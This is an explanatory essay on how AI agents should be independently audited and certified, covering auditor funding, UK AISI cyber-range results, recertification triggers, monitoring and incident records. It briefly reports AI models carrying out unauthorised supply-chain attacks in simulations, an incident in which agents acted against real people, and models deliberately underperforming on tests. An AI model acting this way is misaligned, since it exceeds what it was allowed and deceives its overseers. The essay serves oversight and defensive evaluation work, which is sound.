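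## 2026: Who should test agents, and when a result should expire

Buyers can compare agents on a common set of tasks only if they trust the laboratory that does the testing. The six companies that signed the White House accord may each pick their own auditor, as vendors pick laboratories under the Common Criteria. There are at least three alternatives. A government could run the laboratory, a common fund could assign and pay private laboratories, or the insurers and large customers who stand to lose money could do the testing themselves.

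### Four kinds of laboratory

| Who tests | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity | Power to publish or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Strong on hacking and weapons | Voluntary so far, sometimes deep | No fee from the developer, but exposed to politics | Usually one per country | Can publish, but cannot take a product off the market |
| Private laboratory, chosen and paid by the developer | Depends on whom the developer picks | Whatever the contract allows | Weak | Grows as fast as developers will pay | Whatever the contract allows |
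| Private laboratory, assigned and paid from a common pool | Depends on who qualifies for the pool | Needs a law or an industry agreement | Strong, if developers do not control the pool | Few qualified laboratories at first | The pool's rules could require publication |
| Laboratory run by insurers or large buyers | Good on everyday losses, weaker on rare disasters | Usually only the product on sale | Strong where they bear the loss | Grows with insurance and purchasing | May keep results private, but can refuse to insure or buy |

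UK AISI is the best-staffed government laboratory. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. It also publishes findings that developers may dislike. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

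Relying on one laboratory is risky, however. After the August incident in which agents acted against real people, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If developers had needed AISI's approval to release a model, the pause would have delayed them all or tempted ministers to waive the test. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors can pay more than governments, and that spreading the work among several auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

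Private laboratories can do comparable technical work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI also found a large gap between the two models. But a developer may not mind a report that its new model is very capable, so a result like this is little evidence of whether a paid laboratory would publish something damaging.

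Even if the fee is the same whatever the result, a testing laboratory has a reason to please the developer, because it wants the next contract and early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues cite surveys of Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the US aviation regulator, in which 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management.

In other fields, auditors limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A laboratory whose income came equally from the six companies would get almost 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need other customers, such as companies that build products on these models.

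A common pool would stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did for some polluting factories. The money could come from an industry levy or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million. At that price, auditing six developers four times a year would cost $24 million, well below UK AISI's budget.

Assigning laboratories fairly is harder when each has its own speciality. A simple lottery could send Apollo to assess biological risks, which are outside its speciality. The pool could hold a separate lottery for each speciality, but some specialities may have only one or two qualified laboratories. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety testing of advanced AI.

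An insurer that pays for the harm an agent causes wants honest tests of that agent. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, which leaves them little reason to test for it. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with ordinary losses from using AI, not with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. A large buyer, such as a health service, can refuse an agent that fails its tests, but it can normally examine only the product, and it has no influence over a developer that doesn't sell to organisations like it.

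Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They do want progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from payment by developers, and would require that move for AAL-3 audits. The pool seems most promising for testing office agents against a written profile, since many laboratories could learn to run those tests. Government laboratories are better placed to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, work that may involve state secrets. Until a pool exists, these laboratories could also repeat a random sample of the tests that developers pay for.

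### Who audits the auditors

Whoever pays, someone must decide which laboratories are competent. Avani Desai, who heads the security assessment firm Schellman, argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord leaves this open. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

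Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them. Such a rule could shut out nonprofits and academics with more experience testing models. But Desai is right about the gap, which anyone can confirm by reading the two-page accord.

Accreditation alone would not close this gap. A licensed laboratory passed the PIN terminals, and approved scanning companies certified a shop whose database was open to the internet. In both cases, nobody with the power to punish the evaluators was routinely checking their work.

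Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit, so it could pay staff more than a government agency can, but a government would give final approval to its standards. It would inspect auditors and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. To keep the industry or a single government from capturing it, its board would include many people from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint members.

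Their accreditation programme would have a basic level for everyone and additional qualifications in areas such as alignment or biosecurity. Researchers without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would not be allowed to own shares in the audited company. This would make it easier to recruit from universities and AI companies.

The overseer could check an audit by having another laboratory repeat it with the same access. This should be easier for agents than for most security products, because the second laboratory can rerun the same 3,000 tasks on the same version if the developer has kept that version and its settings.

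The overseer could also plant defects, as the researchers did in their online shop. It might give every laboratory an agent that leaks passwords under certain conditions, then publish which laboratories found the defect. UK AISI has already used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

Strict oversight might deter testing laboratories from taking on the riskiest systems. These laboratories are small compared with the developers, and a developer might sue over a report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith. They want the protection to be narrow enough that either the developer or the auditor remains liable for harm, because an audit could otherwise become another way to escape liability.

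### Eight months of hacking tests

Even a careful, honest laboratory can publish a result that is soon out of date. UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its results changed quickly in 2026:

| Reported | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model |
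| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
| 13 May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| 13 May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never solved |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 runs |

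The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack weakly defended networks, but could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that an OpenAI model had become the second to complete one of the two ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved both. The finding that Mythos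 Preview could not complete one of them, Cooling Tower, had lasted about five weeks.

UK AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network follows many of the usual recommendations for defence, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

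AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, by December there was at least a partial answer to the question about better-defended networks that UK AISI had left open in April.

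Reassuring results most need an expiry date. If a test finds that a model can't break into a network, a later test can overturn that finding even if the model hasn't changed, whereas a successful break-in remains proof of what that version can do. UK AISI has found that models accomplish more when evaluators let them use more computing power, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the computing limit in April's tests.

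According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, models could reliably complete tasks almost six times as long by the end of a year-long evaluation.

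### What should trigger a fresh check

| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) | All results about behaviour, and whether the limits can hold a more capable model | Repeat the behaviour tasks and the attempts to break out |
| New tools or permissions | How much harm the agent can do, and whose text it reads | Test the new tool alone and together with the old ones |
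| Changed safeguards | Results for refusals, limits and monitoring | Repeat the attacks that the safeguard should stop |
| An incident | Whether the tests covered the right situations | Reproduce the incident and add similar tasks |
| A new attack | Every agent with the same weakness | Try the attack on all certified agents that might have it |
| Elapsed time | Assumptions about attackers, prices and customers | Evaluate the agent again by a fixed date |

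An agent's tools need to be tested together because two that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, as when an agent that reads private email also gains access to the web.

Safeguards can change a lot between versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who relied on the old figure would have underestimated the new model's safeguards, but a later change could just as easily make an old figure too optimistic.

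Models, as well as human researchers, can find new attacks. In July, UK AISI reported that recent models with freely downloadable weights had matched the hacking results of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability. If they do, criminals will be able to use them without the developer's safeguards. A laboratory that scored attacks by the skill they require would then have to lower many of its scores.

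Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changes materially, the overseer or auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. This would also let a vendor install an urgent repair immediately and mark the affected result as provisional, so customers would not have to keep running a vulnerable version to stay certified.

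### Why a small model update is hard to call minor

Under assurance continuity, a change to a certified product is minor if it does not reduce the assurance in the certificate. For agents, a change could count as minor if the vendor can show, without running the model, that it cannot affect any result the laboratory relied on. Changing the colour of the approval button would usually pass. Shortening the list of approved email addresses could fail, even though it looks just as safe, because an agent that can no longer email someone might look for another way to send the message.

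With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the printing function doesn't affect the login page. A model has no such separation, since the same weights help produce its politeness, programming skill and tendency to stop at an obstacle. Even light retraining to make its answers shorter could affect all three, and nobody can reliably tell how by inspecting the new weights.

The newer Mythos Preview solved a range that the earlier version, which had the same name, had not. A certifying body would have had little basis for predicting this from a written impact analysis by Anthropic, so someone had to run the tests to find out. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones could partly be luck.

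Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change in ability should trigger recertification. It would be safer to treat every change of weights as potentially major until a short retest is done. The laboratory could rerun a fixed set of tasks within a day or two, leave the certificate in place if the results barely changed, and otherwise start a longer evaluation.

The retest should include the limits around the agent, even if the vendor has not changed them. These limits hold even when the model behaves badly, unless it finds a flaw in the software that enforces them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to get into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra got in on every attempt that finished. A sandbox could fail in the same way after an update to the model inside it.

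### How much of a version's life a result covers

Suppose a laboratory starts testing on the day a developer releases a version and takes m weeks, and the next version replaces it after k weeks. Customers then have a result for the current version during only k − m of those k weeks. The result covers at most

1 − m/k

of the version's life, or none of it if m is as large as k.

| Length of evaluation | Versions last 5 weeks | Versions last 12 weeks | Versions last 26 weeks |
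|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 40% | 75% | 88% |
| 6 weeks | None | 50% | 77% |
| 52 weeks | None | None | None |

About five weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and UK AISI's report on the newer version. Many Common Criteria evaluations take a year, so under these assumptions each certificate would describe an agent the vendor had already replaced. These figures are upper limits because a certifying body also needs time to read the laboratory's report.

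Retesting on a fixed schedule can leave similar gaps. Desai welcomes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1 certification and retests agents every quarter. If versions last five weeks, a vendor could release two new ones between tests.

A vendor could improve coverage by keeping the tested version on sale longer. Some businesses would welcome that stability, but they would have to wait for better safeguards, such as the higher refusal rate of GPT-6 Astra.

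### Testing before release

If the laboratory starts h weeks before release, coverage rises to 1 − (m − h)/k, up to 100%. For a six-week evaluation of a version that lasts 12 weeks, a three-week head start raises coverage from 50% to 75%, and a six-week head start raises it to 100%.

Developers are unlikely to welcome a six-week delay while their rivals are releasing models. They could shorten it by sending the laboratory an early version, but then the tested version may differ from the one customers get. The laboratory would need to compare the two versions' digital fingerprints and repeat at least some of its tests if they did not match.

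Evaluations can be much faster if the tests already exist. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. At the median cost, the 12 runs would have used only about $2,000 of computing. Most of the work was building the range, which took five months but could be done before UK AISI had the model. The public had to wait until 1 December for the results, and four days of hacking tests cannot cover everything in a profile for office agents.

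Early testing also gives developers more leverage, and Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access. Requiring every developer above a certain size to admit an assigned laboratory would reduce this pressure.

### Monitoring after release

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check different things at different intervals. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A release or an incident should prompt its own review, and automated tests should check the model's behaviour continuously.

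Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 300 tasks every night, normally sees it fail 0.1% of them, and raises an alarm if it fails three or more in one night. If the runs are independent, a false alarm would occur about once every nine months. If an update raised the failure rate to 1%, the laboratory would have a 58% chance of noticing on the first night and an 82% chance within two. But if the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the alarm would take about six weeks on average, by which time the developer might have released another version.

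Nightly tests are therefore good at catching large changes but poor at catching small ones. They can also catch changes that the vendor has not reported. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that uses a kind of fingerprint of an online service's output to check whether the model behind it has changed.

Monitoring customers' real tasks would reveal more, since the agent would be less likely to mistake them for a test. But the auditor might see private emails, and would often learn of a failure only after it had harmed someone. A small vendor could probably afford 300 tasks a night, but it could not afford the continuous access that the higher AALs require.

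### Public incident records

An incident can trigger a new check only if the testing laboratory hears about it. California's law requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but a laboratory or customer also needs to know which version was involved and whether other products share the problem.

UK AISI's handling of its own incident is a useful example to follow. In a report published in August, it promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October it explained what it had done and what remained to be done, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why the model had behaved as it did. Readers could compare the promises with the results, as browser makers do with certificate authorities' incident reports.

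Each entry in a public record for agents should give at least:

- the exact version, tools, permissions and safeguards;
- what the agent did and whom it affected;
- when the incident began, when someone noticed it, and who that was;
- the cause, if known, and the repair;
- any earlier incident with the same cause.

Developers could withhold the details of an attack until they had fixed the weakness, but they should disclose immediately that an incident had occurred. Brundage and colleagues point out that press criticism after an honest report may encourage companies to hide the next incident. Penalties should therefore fall mainly on late or misleading reports, and near misses should count as useful warnings, as they do in aviation.

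Buyers should also be careful about ranking agents by their number of entries. A vendor with good monitoring will find incidents that a careless one misses, and a popular agent has more chances to fail. Developers would have to publish roughly how many tasks their agents carried out, because three incidents in 1,000 tasks look the same in a list as three in 10 million.
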